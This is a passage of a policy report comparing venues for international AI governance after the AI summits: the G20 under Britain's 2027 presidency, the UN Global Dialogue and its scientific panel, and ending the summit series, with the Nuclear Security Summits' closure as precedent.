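The oldest surviving G20 work on AI is the principles that leaders adopted in 2019, drawn from the OECD's. In Chapel Hill, the G20 ministers still acknowledged those principles and spoke of sharing the benefits of AI widely, even though the American hosts had little sympathy for international governance. Under South Africa's presidency, the research ministers similarly referred back to earlier work. The text of their meeting, G20 (2025), cites a declaration on the responsible use of science from Brazil's 2024 presidency.

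References like these are easy to keep because they require nothing from the next chair. South Africa's task force needed the next chair to convene it, but the American presidency organised its AI work around an innovation meeting instead. The priorities also changed within a year, from the development goals and human rights that participants began with in Cape Town to prosperity and productivity when ministers met in Chapel Hill.

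The 2019 principles probably lasted because the OECD has permanent staff who kept working on them. The Manchester Compact would also depend on such staff. Its disclosure guardrail, for example, could survive if the OECD collected the incident reports, whereas a new G20 working group might meet for a year and then disappear. Britain would have to arrange the OECD's role before November 2027, since it hands over the G20 presidency soon afterwards.

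The next handover may be easier than the last two, because South Korea, which hosted the Seoul AI summit, is due to chair the G20 in 2028. Two successive presidencies with a record on frontier AI would give the compact a better start than most G20 projects get. But this sequence is a matter of luck, and another country will take over the presidency after South Korea.

The G20 offers only slightly more continuity than the AI summits, since the host picks the agenda in both. Its advantage is that another G20 summit is certain, so a project that one chair neglects can return under the next.

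### How the G20 fares on the six questions

The G20 does best on membership and access to leaders. But Trump and Xi both stayed away from the Johannesburg summit, though Xi sent his premier. A compact requires the US and Chinese governments each to send someone who can commit them, and inviting them doesn't guarantee that they will.

Companies have no settled role in the G20. A business group makes recommendations to each presidency, but it represents industry in general and makes no promises on behalf of AI developers. The American presidency showed at Chapel Hill that a chair can bring developers into meetings with ministers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were due to attend in person and Elon Musk by video, according to Stan, and IANS reports that the ministers also heard from Meta and Google DeepMind. The reports mention no commitments by these companies to the ministers,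 and no Chinese developers among the speakers.

Britain could hold a session with companies in Manchester and ask them for commitments, much as South Korea did in 2024. Chinese developers might well come, since their government would be a full member of the meeting, and this gives the G20 an advantage over the G7. But Britain would have to organise the session on its own, and the next chair would be free to drop it.

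The G20's chair can make its mandate as broad as it wants. The group deals mainly with the world economy, and its members have discussed AI mostly as a source of growth. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and reports to the G20, offers one way to address frontier risk within this economic work. According to Stan, the board's chair told finance ministers in the week of the Chapel Hill meeting that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability. But as with the G7's finance ministers, this covers only part of the danger.

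The G20 represents about two-thirds of the world's population. Fifteen of the Bletchley signatories are members, and six more are represented through the EU or the African Union. The other seven, which have no representation, are Chile, Israel, the Philippines, Singapore, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore has done more work on AI safety than many G20 members. Britain can invite all seven as guests, but guests can't block or approve a text.

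The G20 also brings in Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa, which did not sign at Bletchley, and any of them could hold up the compact. Russia's consent may be especially hard to get, and an AI agreement could easily become a bargaining chip in an argument about the war in Ukraine. The AI summits avoid this problem because a host can leave out a country and publish a text that only some of the guests sign.

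### The London summit of 2009

Britain last hosted the G20 in London in April 2009, during the financial crisis. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) says that leaders there promised an extra $1.1 trillion for the world economy. Enikos reports that Burnham hopes to follow the example of Gordon Brown, who chaired the 2009 summit as prime minister.

Most of the money was to go through the IMF, and governments had already announced part of the total. The leaders also agreed to supervise large hedge funds and to turn the Financial Stability Forum, a small group the G7 founded in 1999, into the Financial Stability Board, which would include all G20 members. Central banks and regulators followed with stricter capital rules for banks in 2010.

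Several conditions made this possible, and only some of them hold for AI. By 2009 the harm had already happened. Banks had failed, trade was collapsing, and every leader in London faced losses at home. With AI, governments are being asked to act mainly on a forecast, and the institute whose letter prompted Burnham's warning was itself highly uncertain. This difference may be shrinking. Burnham told MPs that Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. But a rise in cyberattacks may lead governments to spend more on cyber defence without agreeing to let experts check AI developers.

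The leaders in 2009 could also instruct institutions that already had the power to act. The IMF could lend, and national regulators could require banks to hold more capital. Few governments have comparable authority over AI developers. The EU has its AI Act and California has its law on safety frameworks, but most G20 members could promise independent checks in Manchester without having an agency that could require them.

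American support mattered too. The first leaders' summit, in Washington in November 2008, produced a plan with 47 actions, so Brown inherited a programme that the United States had helped to write, whereas Burnham inherits the Carolina Principles and a request for no new institutions. In London, Barack Obama also helped to settle a dispute over tax havens. France wanted the leaders to endorse an OECD list of them, but China refused because it did not belong to the OECD and wanted to protect Hong Kong and Macau. The leaders agreed only to "note" that the OECD had published the list.

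G20 leaders could use that compromise in Manchester by taking note of the British institute's standards, or of the risk reports that companies file with the OECD. China would not have to endorse the work of bodies it does not belong to. This would be weaker than adopting the standards, but other governments could then cite the standards or reports as recognised by the G20.

The Financial Stability Board may be an even better model than the trillion dollars. Its predecessor already had experience and a small secretariat, and the G20 gave it more members and a broader task. In AI, the obvious candidate for a similar expansion is the network of national testing institutes, whose founding members included the United States but not China. Opening the network to every G20 member would arguably respect Washington's request, since it would create no new institution. But it would also mean American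 and Chinese officials working together on AI safety, which Trump rejected in October.

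## Moving the work to the UN Global Dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is an annual meeting open to every member state. Governments could stop holding the AI summits and take the summits' unfinished business there without creating a new forum. A four-page resolution largely determines what the Dialogue could do with that business.

### What resolution 79/325 created

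In September 2024 the UN's members agreed, in the Global Digital Compact, to start a dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel. They took another eleven months to settle how the two would work. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the terms in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It did so without a vote, so no government, including the American one, objected strongly enough to demand one.

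Both bodies may deal only with non-military AI. This hardly matters when the subject is schools or hospitals, but it is a problem for frontier AI, because a model that can find security flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an army's. A government that wanted to avoid discussing such a model could argue that the subject belonged in another forum. At the opening in Geneva, Secretary-General António Guterres renewed a call for controls on autonomous weapons, as Tanner and colleagues report, but the Dialogue has no mandate to follow it up.

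The Dialogue's stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. The General Assembly gave it seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, especially in developing countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects of AI
- compatibility between different approaches to governance
- human rights
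- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

Frontier AI is not on the list by name, though it fits easily under the first subject.

Each session lasts up to two days, takes place alongside another UN meeting, and alternates between Geneva and New York. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. That summary was the only outcome the resolution provided for at the 2026 session, and governments did not negotiate it. Companies, researchers and civil society groups take part in the discussions, but the resolution contains no procedure for them to make commitments.

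The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs must hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea have been the co-chairs since 16 October 2026, according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. South Korea hosted the summit where AI companies promised safety frameworks, so its government knows which promises companies have not kept.

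The Dialogue has no budget of its own. UN staff must support it and the panel "within existing resources". The General Assembly also invited governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public.

It is also unclear how long the Dialogue will last. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during its 2027–28 session. The Center on International Cooperation dates the review to September 2027, while Oweke expects a later date. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more meeting. The resolution can also be read as allowing more, since it calls for annual sessions and gives no end date. But it names locations only for 2026 and 2027 and leaves open whether the Dialogue will continue.

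### Two days in Geneva

Published attendance figures vary widely. At the closing ceremony, co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia spoke of more than 4,200 registered participants and nearly 170 member states, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts the number of countries above 170. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, gives more than 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations and over 60 ministers.

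The highest figures seem to include people who registered but did not come. CADE's figure is probably the most accurate, because it appeared with the final summary, after the organisers had two months to count. If it is right, about 30 of the UN's 193 members sent nobody, which is still a better turnout than the AI summits have had.

Frontier AI got more attention than in the New Delhi Declaration five months earlier. Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify that developers meet them, as Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI recalled the next morning while co-chairing the safety session. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026), an account by an attendee from an interfaith group, reports that several leaders warned that AI companies were getting close to systems that improve themselves. These leaders thought only the UN had the legitimacy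 to stop AI from crossing dangerous thresholds.

Costa Rica made the most practical proposal. The transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* shows that the country wanted governments to agree on a few basics before the 2027 session, such as shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and ways of testing models in many languages. A speaker from Infosys, an Indian technology company, then explained why even this would be difficult. The company had tried to build an AI tool that matched requirements across rulebooks, and found that the same word could mean different things in different ones. On transparency, an international standard might require a developer to make its model explainable, while the EU's AI Act might require it to keep system logs and other evidence.

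Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, was more hopeful. Officials had compared the G7's Hiroshima framework with Southeast Asian guidance on advanced models and found that the two agreed far more than they conflicted. Such exchanges are useful to people who write rules. But the panel had only 25 minutes, with three for each speaker, and nobody there could decide anything.

The ministers' plenary was much stiffer. The second afternoon began with speakers left over from the first day's list, and one minister after another described a national AI strategy. Many had travelled to Geneva to read out statements that their governments could have emailed to the UN to be put online, as the chair reminded delegates. India's minister called the meeting "a deciding forum", although the resolution did not give it any decisions to make.

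In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of civil society groups said they had few chances to talk directly with governments and that women and Indigenous peoples were poorly represented. They also wanted help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. According to Richardson, African participants complained that high rates of visa refusal kept their experts out of such meetings, and someone proposed an "AI passport". These are serious failings in a forum that promises to include everyone. But visas are a problem for any large meeting in Switzerland, including the AI summit in June 2027.

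### What the co-chairs' summary says about safety

The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. It describes four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
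3. Developers and governments must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and in particular protect children.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

None of the four areas of agreement concerns frontier AI. They cover safety only through the balance of risks and opportunities and the protection of children, even though a whole session dealt with safety and the Secretary-General had asked for common baselines. The co-chairs' account is probably accurate, since an area of agreement has to be something that nearly every delegation accepts, and they also noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

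The consultations before the session help to explain the result. They ran for six months and drew over 1,500 written submissions, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most groups ranked safety first. Only governments, which have the most influence over a UN text, put capacity-building first. If the AI summits moved to the Dialogue as it now works, frontier risk would therefore start as a low priority. It did no better in New Delhi, so this is mainly a problem for people who hope that a move to the UN would restore the subject.

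### The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report*

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It overlaps with the *International AI Safety Report*, and Yoshua Bengio has a leading role in both.

| | UN Scientific Panel | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | General Assembly resolution of August 2025 | Request from governments at the Bletchley summit in 2023 |
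| Leadership | Co-chairs Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa | Yoshua Bengio as chair |
| Choice of experts | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years | More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to comment on drafts |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Risks of general-purpose AI, with a focus on frontier risks since the second edition |
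| Timing | An annual report and shorter briefs; first report in July 2026 | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with updates between them |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Staff and money | Existing UN staff and voluntary donations | Mainly the UK government, with a Canadian institute |

The panel's first report covers seven fields, from AI science to the environment and child safety. Tanner and colleagues highlight several of its findings. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The software tasks that AI agents can handle double in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. The panel also links severe mental health harms to chatbots that flatter their users. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026),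 the panel counts over 40 types of governance instrument, most of them voluntary and internal to companies.

The panel and the Safety Report largely agree on the topics they both cover. Both discuss biological risks, cyberattacks, deepfakes and lost jobs, and both find that developers lack good ways to measure and reduce risks before releasing a model. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they summarise much of the same research and have the same chair.

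The UN panel might be able to replace the Safety Report. It published a brief on the loss of human control within three months of its first report, which shows that it can work on frontier risk. Governments outside the summits would also have less reason to distrust it than the Safety Report. But its 40 members also have to cover culture, energy and human rights, so most of them can't be specialists in advanced models.

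The rules on nationality make this harder. The General Assembly allows at most two members from any one country, so Americans and Chinese can hold no more than four of the 40 seats between them. Costa Rica's speaker said in Geneva that American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025. The cap is a poor way to choose authors for the deepest possible assessment of frontier models, but it is reasonable for a body that speaks to the whole world. Many experts on frontier AI are also citizens of countries other than the US and China, and the panel can consult outsiders informally.

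The panel's independence is also in dispute. In July 2026, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three other researchers published an article titled *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence*. As a precaution, the General Assembly requires members to serve in a personal capacity and disclose conflicts of interest, and it excludes UN employees. But governments vote on the list of members and can choose different people after three years. The Safety Report's independence is vulnerable too, because it depends on one government's money.

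Replacing the panel with the Safety Report would be even harder. The General Assembly would have to rely on a report run from London, and it would lose a body whose members it appointed. Much of what developing countries wanted from the panel, such as its work on the gap in computing power, is outside the Safety Report's current scope.

If only one of the two could survive, most finance or education ministries would get more from the panel, while officials who regulate frontier developers would get more from the Safety Report. Closing either one would save little because neither has many staff.

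### Why many countries prefer the UN

The main argument for moving the work to the UN is legitimacy. According to the panel, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. All of them have a seat at the Dialogue. The Maldives, which has about half a million people, told the plenary that it had not come "to be a footnote", and co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador quoted the line when she closed the meeting.

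Oweke, who used to negotiate for developing countries, explains the preference with two examples from finance. OECD members led the design of international tax rules that many poorer countries think give them too little of the revenue, and those countries are now seeking a new tax convention at the UN. Indebted countries are setting up a borrowers' platform at the UN because creditors largely run the present debt system. Both arrangements have been painful to correct, and with AI, developing countries would rather help write the rules at the start than spend decades trying to change them.

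This argument is strong where safety depends on many governments acting. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, warned in the safety session that developers can move to countries with weak oversight. Governments everywhere also face scams, deepfakes and attacks on their power grids, and they are more likely to report incidents under a system they helped design.

It is much weaker where the danger comes from how companies train the most powerful models. A few companies do this, nearly all of them American or Chinese. Agreement among 190 other countries would put some pressure on them, but a rule that the United States and China accepted would do far more, even if no other country had taken part. The Bletchley summit was designed for this second problem.

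Developing countries have also accepted the UN as a place to discuss what they most want, usually investment. In Geneva, Pakistan and Zimbabwe called for a global fund for AI, and Indonesia summed up its position as "capacity before compliance". These countries might object if a merger filled the two-day Dialogue with discussion of American companies' risk thresholds. They may care about safety too, as Zimbabwe called governance "the guarantor of trust", but they would expect the summits' supporters to offer something in return, most obviously money for computing power.

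The Dialogue's leaders have not asked to take over the summits. López said its task was "not to replace these valuable efforts, but to connect them", and the UN website describes the Dialogue as a complement to existing work. The civil society coalitions also asked for stronger links with the summits, which assumes the summits will continue.

### American opposition

The strongest objection to moving the summits' work to the UN is that the United States opposes it. The US spoke against the idea at a Security Council debate in September 2025, the day before the UN formally launched the Dialogue, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He objected to "bureaucracies and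 centralised control".

Supporters of the UN can reply that the Dialogue controls nothing, and that Kratsios was speaking at the AI summit in New Delhi. The United States objects to international rules wherever governments write them, so keeping the summits separate would not remove the objection.

The American speech in Geneva was milder. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, did not repeat the rejection and spoke mostly about adopting AI. Strickland told the plenary that industry knew the state of the technology and government did not, and that voluntary cooperation between them was "the only AI security approach agile enough" to deal with new problems. That approach would leave room for promises by companies. But Strickland looked forward to "bilateral diplomacy" with partner countries that adopt American technology, and proposed nothing for the UN to do.

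Strickland's lower rank is harder to dismiss because Kratsios had gone to New Delhi himself. After a merger, the summits would probably lose some of the American attention they still have. The first test of a new venue is whether the United States and China both send people who can commit their governments. Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems.

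### What China wants from the UN

China says the UN should be the "main channel" for AI governance. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, repeated the phrase on the first day of the Dialogue, according to *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Jia asked governments to focus on capacity-building and said every country had the right to choose its own AI products without taking sides.

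That last point suits China commercially. Chinese companies offer capable models that anyone can download, while the American government would like its partners to buy American technology. The UN also suits China diplomatically, because developing countries are a large majority there and tend to share its emphasis on access. These interests don't make the Chinese position insincere, but China gives up very little by supporting a forum that can't bind it.

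China has also worked outside the UN. In the same speech, Jia invited delegates to the conference in Shanghai later that month, where China launched its own organisation. If the Dialogue became more demanding, for instance by asking to see how Chinese developers test their models, Beijing could shift its attention to a body it dominates.

The ministry's account of the speech mentions "secure" and "reliable" AI but no severe risks. The omission may mean little, because Jia was speaking in the debate on bridging divides and Chinese leaders have elsewhere called for human control of AI. Nobody yet knows whether China would discuss frontier models in detail at the UN. The South Korean co-chair could find out before May 2027 by proposing the subject as one of the priority areas.

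### Slow agreement and a broad agenda

Including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum all participants will accept, a basic problem that the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes.

In September 2024, the UN's members decided to start the Dialogue, and they will review its achievements in September 2027 at the earliest. If AI agents keep improving at the rate the panel found, the size of the software tasks they can do will have doubled between five and nine times in those three years. By contrast, the Bletchley summit took place less than five months after Britain announced it and produced a text on the first day.

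Some work at the UN can move quickly. The panel decides when to publish its briefs, and the co-chairs finished their summary two months after the session because they did not have to negotiate it. The General Assembly can also settle a dispute by majority vote. But if it voted for limits on frontier AI over American objections, the main effect might be to end American participation.

A broad agenda is easier to fix. The co-chairs identify the main topics, so they could give frontier systems their own session without changing the resolution. In 2026 safety shared a session with the compatibility of national rules, and speakers spent much of the time on compatibility. The Dialogue passes the test of whether a mandate covers frontier risk on paper, as long as nobody insists that a dangerous model is a military matter. But like the New Delhi summit, it has no safeguard against other topics crowding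 out frontier risk.

The organisers could also drop the prepared speeches and have governments send them in writing before the session, which would leave the plenary free for questions to the panel or to companies. But ministers often come because they can give a speech. The organisers would have to accept fewer ministers in exchange for better discussions, and they seem unlikely to do so while attendance is their main evidence of success.

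### Where companies would fit

In Seoul, governments asked named companies for specific promises with a deadline. The Dialogue has no such practice, and companies attend alongside other stakeholders such as universities and charities. Microsoft made no promises about its own models in Geneva. Its president, Brad Smith, spoke there about how governance had fallen behind AI and about a growing gap in AI use between rich and poor countries, Richardson reports.

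The UN can attract senior executives. On 2 July 2026 the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which Tanner and colleagues describe as a body of about 44 people. It includes heads of state and executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. But its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, a cause that any company would be comfortable supporting in public.

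The resolution does not prevent the co-chairs from inviting companies to make safety commitments in New York. China's UN membership would help, because the three Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments but never published a framework would find it harder to stay away from a UN meeting than from one run by the G7. Someone would then have to check the promises every year, but the UN has no staff for this, and some member states would resist paying for it.

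Companies have another reason to prefer a smaller meeting. At the UN, a developer that explains its risk thresholds may face demands about labour, energy use and minerals in the same session. Those demands are often fair, and civil society groups would say that companies should not choose which harms they discuss. But companies can decline to attend, and sixteen of them signed in Seoul, where the request was narrow.

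### Leaders, staff and the coming review

Heads of state, including the president of Estonia, attended the Dialogue, but the leaders of the large AI powers did not. The UN could attract more leaders by moving the Dialogue to September, when many of them are in New York for the General Assembly, but AI would then compete for their attention with that year's wars and other crises.

The Dialogue has more continuity than the AI summits, since it can go on without any government volunteering to host it, and the ITU and UNESCO run its secretariat together. But it has less continuity than the OECD. Much of the work in 2026 fell to the co-chairs' own missions, which López called "quite small". Tammsaar thanked three members of staff who had worked on the session for 249 days. The co-chairs then handed over to two other countries.

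Guterres, who championed the Dialogue, leaves office at the end of 2026, which adds some risk. Chatham House notes in a commentary that his successor could not abolish the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created it, but could give it a lower priority. Chatham House also expects the UN process to be most useful for technical cooperation among countries other than the United States and China, and sees no prospect of binding limits on those two.

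A merger with the UN would therefore suit some of the summits' work much better than the rest. A text like the New Delhi Declaration could move to the Dialogue almost unchanged, but the Seoul commitments could move only if the co-chairs created a procedure for them and the larger developers agreed to use it.

Governments also have a practical reason to wait. Until the Global Digital Compact is reviewed, they would be moving the summits' work to a forum that might soon close. The General Assembly should settle the Dialogue's future by September 2028, a few months before the first year without an AI summit host.

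## Ending the series by decision or by neglect

Governments could end the AI summits instead of merging them into another body, either by deciding to stop or by letting a year pass without a host. The case for deciding to stop rests on four claims: the summits no longer produce agreements on risk, they take up officials' time, they mainly give companies and host governments publicity, and their useful products can continue elsewhere. Each claim has serious supporters, though most of them want to reform the summits rather than end them.

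### The case for stopping

The claim that the summits no longer produce agreements on risk is the easiest to defend, because neither Paris nor New Delhi produced one. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called the Paris statement's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Amnesty International worries about different harms, such as predictive policing and automated welfare decisions, and found no concrete commitments in New Delhi to stop such practices, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the New Delhi summit, blames the size of the event and argues that a platform with so many agendas can't produce a meaningful agreement.

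This is strong evidence against the last two summits but weaker evidence against the summit format, because sixteen companies made specific promises at the Seoul summit. It is a reason to end the series only if later hosts are unlikely to do better.

Critics say much less about the time officials spend on the summits. Tanner and colleagues show how crowded the calendar was in the summer of 2026, but they do not estimate the burden. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* asks whether the summits distract campaigners from national and local fights, such as those over data centres. Ending the summits would save a small foreign ministry a little under a quarter of the working days it spends on the main AI meetings. That saving is worthwhile, but organising the summits better would also save time. In New Delhi, the head of one AI company spent four hours in traffic and missed the gala dinner,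 according to Fortune's *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (2026).

The complaint about publicity has better evidence. Gupta (2026), in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, found that government bodies were involved in about 40% of the 793 public events in New Delhi, and that multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%. Chief executives had their own round table, while labour leaders and human rights defenders had nothing comparable. Gupta, who founded an Indian digital rights group, wrote this the day before the summit opened, so it is a judgement on the programme rather than the results. But Transformer had made a similar complaint about Paris, where delegates sat through repeated promotion of Mistral and other French start-ups.

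The AI Now Institute thinks this publicity does harm, because voluntary promises create "the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. It also complains that executives come to the summits but ignore other international forums. That complaint is fair, but it is also a reason to keep the summits, since governments that want to question the executives need a meeting the executives will attend. Ending the series would not end the publicity either, because a host that wants to announce investments can hold a trade fair.

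The remaining claim is that the summits' useful products can continue elsewhere. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had wanted the Bletchley agenda to survive, concluded after Paris that trying to steer the next summit back to it would be a mistake. Writing for RUSI, he argued that mixing extreme risks with jobs, inclusion and investment would weaken the work on all of them, and that safety needed its own channels, run with technical and security experts. A narrow focus on the most advanced models might also be easier for the United States to accept, because it would not require economy-wide regulation.

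Much of the summits' work already depends on national budgets, so this claim is largely right about the scientific report and the testing institutes. It is less convincing about companies' promises. Chatham House wants experts to develop solutions in small or regional meetings but expects larger gatherings to spread them, and somebody would still have to hold those gatherings.

### Critics who stop short of abolition

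None of these critics asks governments to end the series. Ó hÉigeartaigh comes closest, but would remove frontier safety from the summits and keep them for other subjects. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, proposes first splitting the summits into one track on frontier AI and another on public benefits, and considering a new forum only if that fails.

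The AI Now Institute asks "Should we even engage?" but still does so, through a series of public conversations timed for the New Delhi summit. Alanoca and Okolo object to corporate capture and want the Geneva summit to have dates that do not exclude whole regions, a role for civil society in designing the agenda, and support for people who can't afford to stay in the city. Chatham House prefers smaller meetings but agrees with other experts that "an imperfect summit is better than no summit at all". Transformer and Amnesty want binding rules, which governments might not write whether or not there is a summit.

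The case for ending the summits therefore combines complaints from people who mostly do not think they should end. Some may be reluctant to end them because the summits give their organisations an audience. They may also have looked at the alternatives and found them worse.

### What governments would lose

The most concrete loss would be deadlines for companies. The one set in Seoul seems to have helped prompt nine safety frameworks. Velasco and colleagues think the summits' regular rhythm turned early discussions into firm commitments. People who have worked on other summits report the same effect. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Some reflections on nuclear security diplomacy* argues that governments had to answer for their nuclear security promises as long as they expected another summit. Wilton Park's *Summit for Democracy* (2024) reports that participants in a British meeting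 on the future of the democracy summits also valued a process with deadlines because it gets things done.

This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because the New Delhi summit set no new deadline for the frameworks. If governments ended the series, they would lose only the chance to set one in future.

They would also lose some access to leaders. Wilton Park's participants pointed out that a summit helps officials inside their own governments, because a leader who has made a promise abroad can tell ministries to prioritize it. G7 and G20 leaders would still meet every year, so the loss would fall mostly on governments outside both groups, including Switzerland and Singapore.

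A third disadvantage might appear only in an emergency. Ó hÉigeartaigh expects that a major security incident involving a powerful model could make governments care about AI risk again. If the summits had ended, governments would have to agree on a host, a guest list and a purpose during the incident. Britain organised Bletchley quickly by diplomatic standards, but it still took almost five months, which would be slow in an emergency.

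But an annual summit is not much use in an emergency either. If something went wrong in July 2027, the next scheduled meeting could be almost a year away. An existing group of officials who know each other and can call their leaders together would help. The G20's finance ministers were such a group when the banks collapsed in 2008. Governments could keep a similar group for AI without an annual summit, if they gave its members enough authority.

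### How the Nuclear Security Summits closed

Governments tried almost exactly this with nuclear security, which means keeping nuclear material away from thieves and terrorists. President Barack Obama started a series of summits in Washington in 2010, followed by Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Like the AI summits, they had no treaty and relied on voluntary promises. Groups of countries often made these promises together, in what diplomats called gift baskets.

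The leaders themselves ended the Nuclear Security Summits in 2016. Their final communiqué (Nuclear Security Summit, 2016) announced the end of the process "in this format" and came with action plans for five bodies that would continue the work. These were the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN, the police organisation INTERPOL, and two partnerships of governments, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism and the Global Partnership. The G7 countries and Russia founded the Global Partnership in 2002 to dismantle and control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

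The leaders also left a group in charge of following up. The Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Sustaining Action To Strengthen Global Nuclear Security* (2016) lists 39 countries, including the United States, China and India, that agreed to set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group. Russia, which has the largest nuclear stockpiles, is not among them. Each member would appoint a senior official, and the group would meet every year alongside the IAEA's General Conference to assess whether governments were keeping their promises. It could also recommend another summit.

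Some observers doubted at the time that this would be enough. The European Leadership Network's *After NSS glamour, sustainability questions linger* warned that without leaders' involvement, the subject could become a technical concern that got too little attention, at least until terrorists used such material in an attack.

Roth and Bunn, in *Assessing Progress on Nuclear Security Action Plans*, checked the results nearly four years later.

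| Body | New steps in its action plan | Result after nearly four years |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | A higher priority for nuclear security, regular ministerial meetings, sufficient money | Some activity in all 13 areas of the plan; annual spending by its nuclear security division fell from €38 million to €24 million |
| Global Initiative | More training in detecting nuclear material, tracing it and responding to incidents | Three more member countries and steady support, but little work on guarding the material itself |
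| Global Partnership | A fund for urgent projects, more members, a higher profile with G7 leaders | Tens of millions of dollars in planned projects, but apparently none of the three new steps |
| INTERPOL | Better data, support for investigations, training, more resources | Progress in every area, although staff left an online course unfinished |
| UN | Stronger use of an existing Security Council resolution, more parties to a treaty on nuclear terrorism | Twelve more parties to the treaty; a review of the resolution added no new work on nuclear security |

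The plans were undemanding, and many items were for governments to support work already under way. One item in the IAEA plan published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was to argue that the agency should "continue its leading role" in coordination. Roth and Bunn conclude that the five bodies had not taken over any substantial part of the summits' role. Governments made no new international commitments on nuclear security in the four years after the last summit.

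One reason was that the summits included only some members of the bodies they were handing work to. The participating countries couldn't instruct the IAEA, so they promised to argue for the plan inside it. Members that had not been invited to the summits did not want the agency to follow decisions they had no part in. The same could easily happen with AI, because only 86 countries backed the New Delhi Declaration, fewer than half the members of the UN.

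INTERPOL did best, and its staff used the plan as a road map. The summit countries had coordinated closely with them in writing it, so it matched what the organisation already hoped to do. This made the plan easier to carry out, but also less ambitious.

### What happened to political attention

The first test came in December 2016, eight months after the last summit, when ministers met at the IAEA. According to Roth and Bunn, the ministers read out five-minute statements, held no real discussion and adopted a weaker declaration than in 2013. The Contact Group was more useful, but it worked slowly because it no longer had a summit deadline or direct access to leaders.

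By 2025 the position was worse. Laura Holgate, who had helped prepare the summits at the White House, called the Contact Group "moribund". Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, also found the following:

- The Global Initiative had suspended its work because the United States and Russia could no longer lead it together.
- The Global Partnership had turned mainly to chemical and biological threats.
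- The IAEA carried out only three expert reviews of countries' security in 2024, compared with five or six a year before the pandemic.
- Of the 11 joint pledges from the summits that the IAEA had circulated, only one, on threats from insiders, had attracted new countries in the previous five years.
- One government that had hosted a summit had explicitly stated that its focus on nuclear security was over.

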